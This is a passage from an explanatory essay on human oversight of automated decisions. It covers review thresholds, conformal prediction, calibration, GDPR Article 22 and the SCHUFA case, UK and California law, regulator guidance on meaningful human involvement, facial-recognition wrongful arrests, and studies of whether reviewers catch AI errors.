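| Recommendation | C | Threshold for p | Scores that call for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | €5,000 | 0.03 + 20/5,000 = 0.034 | Above 3.4 and below 60 |
| Grant | €100 | 0.03 + 20/100 = 0.23 | From 60 to just under 77 |

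If a recommended grant has a score of 70, p is 0.30. The expected harm is €30 without a review and €23 with one, so the file goes to a person. At a score of 85, the expected harm without a review is €15, and the software pays the grant.

On an ordinary day, 31 of the 800 recommended grants score below 77. Another nine have higher scores but conflicting or unfamiliar data, and in past files with the same problems more than 23% of the outputs were wrong. For these nine, the office uses that error rate as p instead of relying on the score. The rule sends 40 grants to a person and leaves 760 to the software. This increases the reviewers' daily load from 200 files to 240 and reduces the time for each from 21 minutes to 17.5.

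For refusals, the calculation gives almost the same result as the blanket rule. It would exempt only scores of 3.4 or less from review, but the office reviews those too because the formula does not account for an applicant's claim to a human decision.

The result for grants depends heavily on C. If the office recovered less of its overpayments and put the harm at €500, the threshold for p would drop to 0.07, and every grant with a score below 93 would go to review. Many organisations would struggle to defend either figure. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, acknowledge that the cost of a review is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the harm of an error, such as staff time and homelessness. They describe two alternatives. The office could set a maximum error rate for the grants it pays without review, and then review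 as few as possible. Or it could fix the share that the software settles, here 95%, and review the riskiest 5%. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected harm. The office would not have to price a review, but it would still have to choose the error rate or the share. With a fixed share, it would also review only 40 grants on a day when 100 needed it.

The formula also uses the same C for the tool's errors and the reviewer's, although the two can cause different amounts of harm. When the tool wrongly recommends a grant, the office loses €100. A reviewer who overturns a correct recommendation refuses someone who qualifies, which causes €5,000 of harm. At a score of 70, a 3% chance of that mistake adds about €105 to the expected cost of the review (0.7 × 0.03 × 5,000), far more than the review could save. The calculation for grants therefore holds only if reviewers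 hardly ever overturn a correct recommendation. The office could ask a second reviewer to confirm any refusal that overturns a recommended grant, although that would raise r.

The value of q also differs between cases. If reviewers made mistakes on a quarter of the files with foreign pensions, the threshold for those grants would be 0.45. No recommended grant with a score of 60 or more has a p above 0.40, so none of those with foreign pensions would go to review on the score alone until the office had trained someone in foreign pensions.

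### Conformal prediction

The threshold is useful only if p is roughly right. Conformal prediction is a method that takes less on trust from the model, because it compares each new case with past cases whose correct answers are known. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show how to use it as a reject option. In the benefits office it would work as follows:

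1. The office collects 99 past applications with known correct answers and picks a tolerance for error, say 5%.
2. It chooses a measure of how strange an application looks with a given answer attached. One possibility is the distance between the applicant's income, hours and household and those of the most similar people who had that answer.
3. For a new application, the software assumes that the answer is "qualifies", measures how strange this makes the application, and works out what share of all 100 applications, including the new one, are at least as strange.
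4. It does the same for "does not qualify".
5. It keeps each answer whose share is above 5%.

The number of answers left determines what happens next.

| Share for "qualifies" | Share for "does not qualify" | Answers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | Qualifies | The software uses the answer |
| 40% | 12% | Both | Ambiguous case; a reviewer decides |
| 3% | 1% | Neither | Novel case; a reviewer decides |

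Over many applications, the correct answer will be missing from those kept no more than about 5% of the time, whatever model the office uses and however its data are distributed.

This guarantee covers all applications, but the office cares about the ones the software settles. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that several earlier papers gave the wrong error rate for single answers. The software cannot be wrong when it keeps both answers, so its errors fall among the other applications. Suppose the office chooses a 5% error rate, and the software keeps both answers for 60 of 100 applications and one answer for the other 40. All five expected errors then fall among those 40, so the error rate for the applications it settles is 12.5%.

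The guarantee also requires that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old and new cases is equally likely. If a factory closes and the office receives applications from hundreds of dismissed workers, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with last year's. The guarantee also holds only on average across everyone. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) mentions a proof that, for an arbitrary continuous distribution, no method can give the same guarantee for every kind of input. An office could meet its 5% error rate overall while getting a much larger share of part-time workers' cases wrong.

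### Errors that confidence does not reveal

All these methods work best when a model's wrong outputs come with low confidence, which is not always the case. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need it to work, because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

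Jones and colleagues tested the reject option on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays, each with a misleading association of this kind. They measured accuracy on the cases the model still answered as they raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results were much less encouraging for the group for which the model was least accurate. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for that group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

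On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other, accuracy rose in every group when the model answered only the half of cases for which its confidence was highest. It rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. The researchers also compared the models with a benchmark that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The worst-served groups would have done better under the benchmark.

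None of the five datasets involves welfare or hiring, and the researchers chose them because earlier work had shown that models perform unevenly on them, but a benefits office could easily have the same problem. If its system had learned that two employers usually mean a comfortable income, it would misjudge people with two very small jobs with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would not send their cases to reviewers. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that evens out accuracy between groups from the start, rejecting uncertain cases helped every group. The method requires the developer to know which group each training case belongs to, and an office may not hold that information or be allowed to use it.

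A confidence score can also become unreliable after launch. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of applicants with a score of 90 qualify. Suppose this was true when the office bought the system, but a new kind of short contract has since spread and 30% of applicants with that score now do not qualify. The true p is now 0.30, above the threshold of 0.23, but the software still computes 0.10 and pays. The queue of edge cases does not grow, so a supervisor who watches only the queue would not notice the change.

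*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment systems that extract facts from CVs, score the applicants and draw up a shortlist, sometimes with a language model recommending the score directly. If a user asks such a model how confident it is, it may reply "95%", but that figure is generated text like the rest of the reply and has no fixed connection to how often the model is wrong. The employer can learn the error rate only by checking the answers. If 75 of 500 answers that came with "95%" turn out to be wrong, the employer should set p at 0.15 for such answers and check again whenever the vendor changes the model.

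Even an accurate confidence figure may be based on the wrong facts. CVs vary in layout, which makes extracting information from them error-prone, according to Punzi and colleagues. If the software drops a job from an applicant's history, a later step may report high confidence in a score based on the incomplete history. Punzi and colleagues also warn that companies building on another firm's model may not get the technical information they need to explain or check its behaviour.

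### Flags from people, and random checks

Staff and applicants often know things that the software has no field for. A clerk may learn that an applicant has left her husband, but the system still counts his wage. Both clerks and applicants need a way to send a file to a reviewer, whatever the score, without first having to prove that the output is wrong. The form could ask applicants whether anything has changed in the last three months that official records may not show. This question would have brought out the fact that mattered in the case of the woman with the dismissal letter. A "yes" would take the case out of automatic processing.

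Applicants will not flag every problem. An applicant has little reason to question an error in her favour, and someone in urgent need of money may say there is no problem because she fears a delay. Others will not realise that the office's records are out of date. Clerks may miss these problems too, because they see only some of the files and automation bias can keep them from questioning the AI's output on those.

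The office should therefore also review a random sample of the 760 unflagged grants, because files picked for looking suspicious reveal little about the ones that look fine. Suppose reviewers check 20 a day, at a cost of €400, and after 20 working days have found 12 wrong grants among 400 files. The estimated error rate is 3%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. If they had found 60 wrong grants, or 15%, the office would know that its scores were badly off or that its checks were missing some kind of case, and it could read the 60 files to find out which.

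These reviews also supply data that the office cannot get any other way. If reviewers saw only refusals and flagged grants, the office would learn the correct answer only for cases that already looked serious or doubtful. It would then recalculate p and retrain its software without any evidence about unflagged errors that the software made with high confidence.

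## What it takes not to rely solely on an output

Under the benefits office's rules, reviewers receive 200 recommended refusals and 40 doubtful grants a day. A reviewer could click "confirm" on all 240 without opening one, and the office would have a record of 240 human decisions even though the software had settled every case. Green objects that this makes a ban on "solely" automated decisions easy to evade. The effect of a law or policy therefore largely depends on what it requires of the reviewer beyond the click.

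### Degrees of reliance

People can rely on an output to different degrees, and lawmakers have attached duties to several of these degrees. The example in the table is the woman who lost one of her two jobs. Her score is 46, the threshold is 60, and her file contains the letter of dismissal.

| Degree of reliance | How the reviewer handles her file | Rules that use roughly this degree |
|---|---|---|
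| Sole | Refuses because the screen recommends it, without opening the file | Article 22 of the GDPR; the UK's Article 22A; the ban in California's SB 947 |
| Primary | Starts from the refusal and departs from it only if something in the file clearly contradicts it | SB 947's duty to corroborate; "a principal basis" in the American memorandum M-25-21 |
| Material | Works out her income from the file, but lets the score tip the balance if the result is close to the limit | Colorado's SB 26-189 ("materially influence") |
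| One factor among several | Decides from the letter, the form and the records, and treats the score as one more piece of evidence | California's anti-discrimination rules, which also cover systems that only facilitate a decision |

One way to tell these degrees of reliance apart is to imagine raising the score to 85 and leaving the rest of the file unchanged. Under sole reliance, the decision always changes with the score. Under primary reliance it usually does, and under material reliance it changes only in close cases. If the score is one factor among several, the decision rarely changes. None of these rules sets a percentage, so lawyers can argue about where one degree ends and the next begins. A reviewer can also shift from one degree to another within an afternoon as they tire.

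How heavily a reviewer relies on an output is separate from whether she could have changed the result. A reviewer who follows the score in 95 of 100 cases may have read all 100 files and found that the system was right in 95 of them.

### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" but does not define the phrase. In joint guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, under which one human click anywhere in the process would take a decision outside the rule. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes their position that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

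The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21. The case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for its data on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

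The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. If it was not, the court saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

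The CJEU agreed that there was a gap. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, as the law firm Noerr explains in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*. The calculation counts as an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

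The judgment moves the legal question to an earlier step. A clerk may have handled OQ's loan application, but nobody weighed her circumstances when SCHUFA's software produced the score. According to a Dutch senate paper (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 therefore applies if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even when a person takes the final decision. This test is closer to primary reliance than to sole reliance. The European Parliament failed to get the word "predominantly" into the GDPR, but the Court's ruling has some of the same effect for scores that one organisation produces and another uses.

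A score that counts as a decision is allowed only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a national law that authorises it. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that the German provision on scoring qualified, because it regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them.

The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is less clear. The Court was closing a gap between three parties, whereas the invented benefits office calculates its own scores and can explain them. If the office bought the scores from a vendor and refused nearly everyone who scored below 60, the vendor's calculation might itself be a decision under Article 22. The phrase "in almost all cases" is also an awkward measure, because careful clerks would follow a reliable score just as often.

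The Dutch authority took account of the judgment and, according to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, still concluded that software may use profiling to select people for checks without a special law, provided that any consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. On that view, a score that puts a benefit claim in an investigator's queue could stay outside Article 22 if the office kept paying the benefit until the investigator had examined the claim.

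### The UK's new definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* explains that Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. The page also confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

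The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, described a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome". The ICO had long added that human involvement must be active, so it regards the new definition as a clarification. The change still helps people who challenge decisions, because an organisation can no longer argue from the plain meaning of "solely" that a clerk's click was enough human involvement.

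Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than under the EU's ban. A British organisation may generally make a solely automated decision with serious effects if it gives people information about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention and lets them contest the result as safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An employer can therefore often choose between involving a person in every decision and automating with these safeguards. If it wants a person to decide every dismissal, for example, it may have to write that into its own policy.

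### California's two tiers

SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an output to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on an output, a person must corroborate the decision. According to the text on CalMatters, the employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". After relying primarily on an output, the employer must also notify the employee, who can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

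The law does not define "primarily relies". Crowell & Moring, a law firm, expects the phrase to be the "central battleground" in early enforcement (*California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law*, 2026). Employers have a reason to say they did not rely primarily on a system, since they then need neither the corroboration nor the notice. The burden of proof limits this tactic, because once someone has shown that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the requirements. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages.

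Legislators narrowed the duty as the bill progressed. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever the employer used an output to assist in the decision. A later analysis describes a version that required the investigation only for decisions that relied primarily on an output. The signed law requires only corroboration. The reviewer can use other evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may instead use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output.

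That alternative gives little protection against bad data. If a warehouse time clock runs ten minutes fast, the software might flag twelve late arrivals for an employee who was on time every day. A manager who then counts twelve late entries in the clock records has corroborated the output with the data behind it, but hasn't caught the error. Similarly, a reviewer who compared the score of the woman in the benefits office with her tax record would find the same outdated wage in both and confirm the refusal.

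### What the reviewer needs

Two data protection regulators have set out in detail what makes human involvement meaningful. The UK's ICO does so in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that it updated on 31 March 2026. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO opened a consultation on the draft and intends it to inform a statutory code of practice. The Dutch authority announced its final guidance in July 2025, in the press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), after a consultation that began in March. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act also set requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems.

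| Condition | ICO draft | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation version | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Freedom to overrule the system in practice as well as on paper | Authority to oversee the system and the ability to disregard its output |
| Competence | Training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Ability to make the decision, plus a general understanding of the system | Competence and training, including awareness of automation bias |
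| Information | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including those the system did not process | Ability to interpret the output correctly |
| Time | Not among the listed criteria | Enough for the decision in question, with no fixed minimum | Not listed separately, though deployers must give "necessary support" |
| Moment of action | Before the decision applies to the person, in every case | Before the final decision, and possibly at several points | While the system is in use |

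The formal power to override an output may be of little use if reviewers don't know how to use it or are discouraged from doing so. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who receives an automated email about an underperforming employee. She sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to make changes in the system. The authority also reports that a trainer who had helped design the Polish profiling system for jobseekers warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The guidance recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for honest mistakes.

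Instructions can also undermine reviewers' authority. In another Dutch example, reviewers at an intermediary that assesses insurance claims can change any single result, but their employer tells them not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

A useful question about competence in the Dutch guidance is whether the reviewers could make the decision without the system. If they couldn't, they will struggle to notice when it is wrong. They also need to know how often the system makes mistakes and which groups it flags more often. If one person doesn't have both, say, medical and technical knowledge, the authority suggests a team. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't accept results uncritically.

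The regulators differ most over what information a reviewer should use. The ICO expects a reviewer to consider "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". The Dutch authority also wants reviewers to be free to consider facts the system never processed, and warns that without this freedom the decision could still count as solely automated. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* indicates that the final version keeps this requirement.

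Both regulators use an example about lateness. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who read only the clock records could pass the ICO's test as the example describes it, but would not find out about the appointment.

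The authority acknowledges that the broader Dutch requirement has drawbacks. Asking for more information intrudes on people's privacy and can distress them, and a reviewer who weighs more facts has more room for her own prejudices. An organisation can therefore set limits. The benefits office, for example, could let reviewers use anything in the file and phone the applicant about an unclear point, but not search her social media accounts.

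The ICO's list of conditions leaves out time. The Dutch authority considers a reviewer's involvement less meaningful the less time she has. It quotes research on social media moderators who typically had "only a few seconds" for each item, and whom the researcher hesitated to call decision-makers. A reviewer with so little time could hardly take the relevant data into account, so she would probably fail the ICO's test too. But an organisation that used the ICO's five criteria as a checklist could overlook the problem until somebody complained.

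Both regulators want the person to act while the result can still change. The ICO does not count designing the system or only typing in the data as involvement in a decision about an individual. Spot checks are not enough either, because they do nothing for the people whose cases nobody checked. The benefits office can therefore estimate how often the software is wrong by reviewing a random sample of grants, but the review does not make the other grants human decisions.

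The Dutch authority adds that a reviewer has less influence if she sees only a finished conclusion. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a person several facts from which to draw a conclusion. Screen layout also affects reviewers, for example when a risk score is shown in red.

The AI Act has a broader purpose than either regulator's guidance. Its oversight requirements aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", a line the Dutch authority quotes. Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to suitable people. Those people need not judge every case, so an office could meet the Act's requirements with good monitoring and still break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody considered the individual refusals.

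### Green candidates and red ones

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to examine how these conditions work in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of the tools give each applicant a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates for the next stage by hand.

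In the ICO's case study, a manager sees a red, amber or green score for each candidate and can read the candidate's answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.

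The same manager, using the same software on the same day, was meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others. She had the authority to advance a red candidate and had the answers in front of her, but she didn't read them. An employer that checks only whether its managers have the necessary powers, training and access would miss this.

She wants to find good candidates, so time spent on low scorers understandably looks wasted to her. But a strong applicant whom the software has misjudged will be among the people she doesn't read about, so she has no chance to learn that it makes such mistakes. Average review times can also hide this pattern. If she spends ten minutes on each of 30 green candidates and five seconds on each of 200 red ones, her average is 83 seconds per candidate, even though most candidates got only five.

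The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they had reduced that risk. However, its report does not give the share of rejected applications that no one read, and thirty employers may not represent the rest. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the ICO's guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

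An employer in this position can change how managers work or accept that the software is rejecting people. The ICO gives an example of acceptable human review, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides. An employer that keeps its current process must provide the safeguards for automated decisions to everyone the software turns down.

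The ICO treats simple filters differently from fit scores. Its draft guidance gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the others. The ICO regards this as a human decision that the software only applies. An employer might use the same reasoning to let software reject applicants for a driving job who have no licence. That seems reasonable for a clear criterion, but an applicant who ticked the wrong box would be rejected without anyone looking at her form. According to the Dutch guidance, organisations can generally arrange meaningful review of fixed-rule systems quite easily.

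### Facial recognition and the witness line-up

The hiring manager ignored information she had. Police officers who use facial recognition can make more effort than she did and still add no information independent of the output. The software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns people who look similar.

In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation into arrests made after such matches. Its reporters reviewed documents from 23 American police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested suspects without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, as an extract on Slashdot shows. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that these departments ignored municipal standards and in most cases failed to gather basic information such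 as alibis. The investigation describes eight wrongful arrests. The Post could only use departments with detailed records, so 15 out of 23 is not a national rate. Few departments keep such records, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

Police arrested Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four, based on a facial recognition match, although he had no apparent ties to the crime scene. He could not pay the $75,000 bond, and clearing his name took more than two years. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another potential suspect. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* quotes the Post's account of the case.

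People made all these arrests and had full authority not to. The Post found that in several cases officers had either relied on their own judgement that the match was the right person or shown the suspect's photograph to witnesses. Either step appears to provide a second source of evidence.

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains why a line-up built from a facial recognition match is unreliable. The software picks out people who resemble the offender, so when it is wrong, it tends to produce an innocent lookalike. Police then place his photograph among those of people who look less like the offender, and the witness chooses him. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. The same resemblance can mislead both the software and the witness, so the witness's choice does not corroborate the match.

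Invented figures can illustrate how much value the line-up loses. Suppose the match has a 50% chance of being right, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | How many times likelier the pick is if he is guilty | Chance that he is guilty after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a tip that had nothing to do with his looks | 10% | 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 | 86% |
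| Through software that searched for similar faces | 50% | 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 | 55% |

In the second row, the identification raises the chance of guilt by only five percentage points. But the case file contains a match and an eyewitness identification of the same man, so a prosecutor who did not know how police had chosen him could easily think the case was strong.

An officer who compares the two photographs himself has the same problem, because he is using the data from which the software produced its output. SB 947 would accept such data as corroboration in a dismissal. For systems that identify people remotely, Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police. A second person may catch a careless comparison, but a close resemblance can mislead both people.

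Evidence is independent if it could contradict a false match. Fingerprints, a confirmed alibi or a record showing that the suspect's phone was in another city would qualify. A department rule that requires "corroboration" before an arrest offers little protection unless it excludes the officer's own comparison and any line-up prompted by the match.

### A test for a single case

An office can check whether it has avoided sole reliance in a case by asking whether the reviewer could have reached a different result with the information she had. She needs the authority and competence to do so, and enough time before the decision takes effect. It helps to name a specific way the output might be wrong, because a reviewer may be able to detect some errors but not others.

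| Case | Possible error in the output | Could the reviewer have reached another result? |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits reviewer opens the woman's file | The tax record shows a wage she no longer earns | Yes, because the file contains the letter of dismissal |
| A hiring manager glances at a red score | The software misjudged the applicant's answers | No, because she did not read the answers |
| A warehouse manager counts late entries | The clock runs fast | No, because every entry contains the same error |
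| An officer compares a match with the camera image | The match is a lookalike | Hardly, because the resemblance misleads him too |
| A bank clerk receives a credit score | The credit agency holds a false entry about the customer | Only by giving the score less weight, because she cannot see the entry |

A reviewer can agree with the output and still pass, as long as she examined evidence that could have changed her mind. Her decision may nevertheless be wrong, since she can overlook an error even when she has every opportunity to correct it.

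The ICO advises organisations to record how the person was involved. An entry such as "output reviewed and confirmed" would fit every row of the table. "Phoned the employer, who confirmed that the applicant still works 30 hours a week" shows an auditor what the reviewer checked and which answer would have led her to grant the benefit.

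## Whether human judgement makes these decisions better

A reviewer in the benefits office can read the whole file, weigh the evidence and reach her own conclusion, and her decision can still be worse than the one the software recommended. The claim that the rule makes decisions more accurate therefore depends on four premises:

1. The system gets some serious cases wrong.
2. The reviewer has information or reasons that the system lacks.
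3. She can tell which outputs are wrong.
4. She acts on what she has noticed.

Researchers have tested all four, mostly on doctors and American judges. The third premise has fared worst.

### How often the systems are wrong

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

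Risk scores in criminal courts predict reoffending better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial. With an AUC of 0.70, a tool gives the higher score to the defendant who doesn't reoffend in three of every ten such pairs.

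Most of these court tools use older statistical methods and a few factors such as age and criminal record. Language models can do much more, but they also fail on difficult cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 260 simulated consultations they had chosen for their difficulty. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of them.

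People who review one case at a time cannot see some errors. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. Its cost predictions were accurate, so a nurse checking a single score would have had no reason to object. In a simulation, the researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, and Black patients' enrolment in extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Only the people who chose what the algorithm should predict could have made that correction.

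### What the reviewer knows and the system doesn't

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out the second premise in simple notation. A risk tool's prediction, f(X), depends only on recorded facts, X, such as age and charges. A judge's prediction, g(X, U, ε), also depends on things she sees that nobody entered in the database, U, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and on what they call noise, ε, the effect of irrelevant cues and her own tiredness. Seeing U helps her only if she gains more from it than she loses to ε, and she can't always tell the two apart, since a defendant who stares at the floor may be sorry or just tired.

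The best real-world example comes from Allegheny County's child welfare tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied what screening staff did while the tool was miscalculating some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. The staff could see the correct information in the county's own records. This let them make better-informed decisions, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, accepts that they overrode many of the errors.

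This evidence is stronger than a laboratory test in one respect, because the errors were accidental and the staff were deciding about real families. However, it comes from a single agency, and anyone with access to the records could have discovered the fault. The woman's dismissal letter lets the benefits reviewer discover an error in the same way.

Doctors sometimes catch an AI system's mistakes because they have information it lacks. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE, an experimental Google system, on the records of patients with suspected inherited heart disease (*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 2026). In one case, two tests gave different figures for the share of blood that the patient's heart pumped out with each beat. AMIE, which had not received the dates, concluded that one figure must be an error. A cardiologist looked through the chart and found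 that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, so both figures were right.

In other jobs, the reviewer and the software work from the same information. A radiologist checking a mammogram, for example, has no further evidence to find, so she can add only her skill at reading the image.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

A reviewer who overturns many wrong outputs may still do more harm than good, because correct outputs are usually far more common. Suppose 20 of the benefits office's 200 recommended refusals are wrong. The reviewers overturn half of the wrong refusals, but also 5% of the 180 correct ones. This corrects ten errors and introduces nine, so the office pays for 200 reviews to reduce its errors by one.

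These reviewers will reduce the total number of errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one, because there are nine right refusals for every wrong one. If the vendor improves the system until only four of the 200 refusals are wrong, the ratio must exceed 49, so reviewers need to be better at telling wrong refusals from right ones as the software improves.

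The calculation changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. At the values used earlier, €5,000 for a wrong refusal and €100 for a wrong grant, even reviewers who overturned a random tenth of the refusals would reduce the total harm. They would correct two wrong refusals, preventing €10,000 of harm, and add 18 wrong grants, causing €1,800 of harm. But the office could get a better result without reviewers by lowering its threshold.

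Researchers can measure these rates directly only if they know the right answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures on greenhouse gas emissions against ten tables from company reports. Each question named an AI system as the source of the figure. Experts had already established the correct values. Courts have no such set of correct answers, because if a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime while free.

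#### Radiologists with a fake assistant

The clearest experiment on the third premise is by Dratsch and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

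The last column below applies the reported rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct readings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 25 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 26 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | Between 28 and 29 |
| Anyone who copied every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 28 |

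Even the most experienced group only just matched the accuracy of a machine that was wrong 30% of the time. They corrected nearly half of its errors, but they also rejected about one in six of its correct suggestions.

The experiment probably overstates how badly radiologists would do at work, because systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this invented one and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. It is still good evidence that people with years of training follow wrong advice they could have rejected. The source of the advice may matter less than one would expect. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

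#### Missed cancers, training and lost practice

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers apparently became less vigilant where the software marked nothing. The test was small and used cases selected to contain many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

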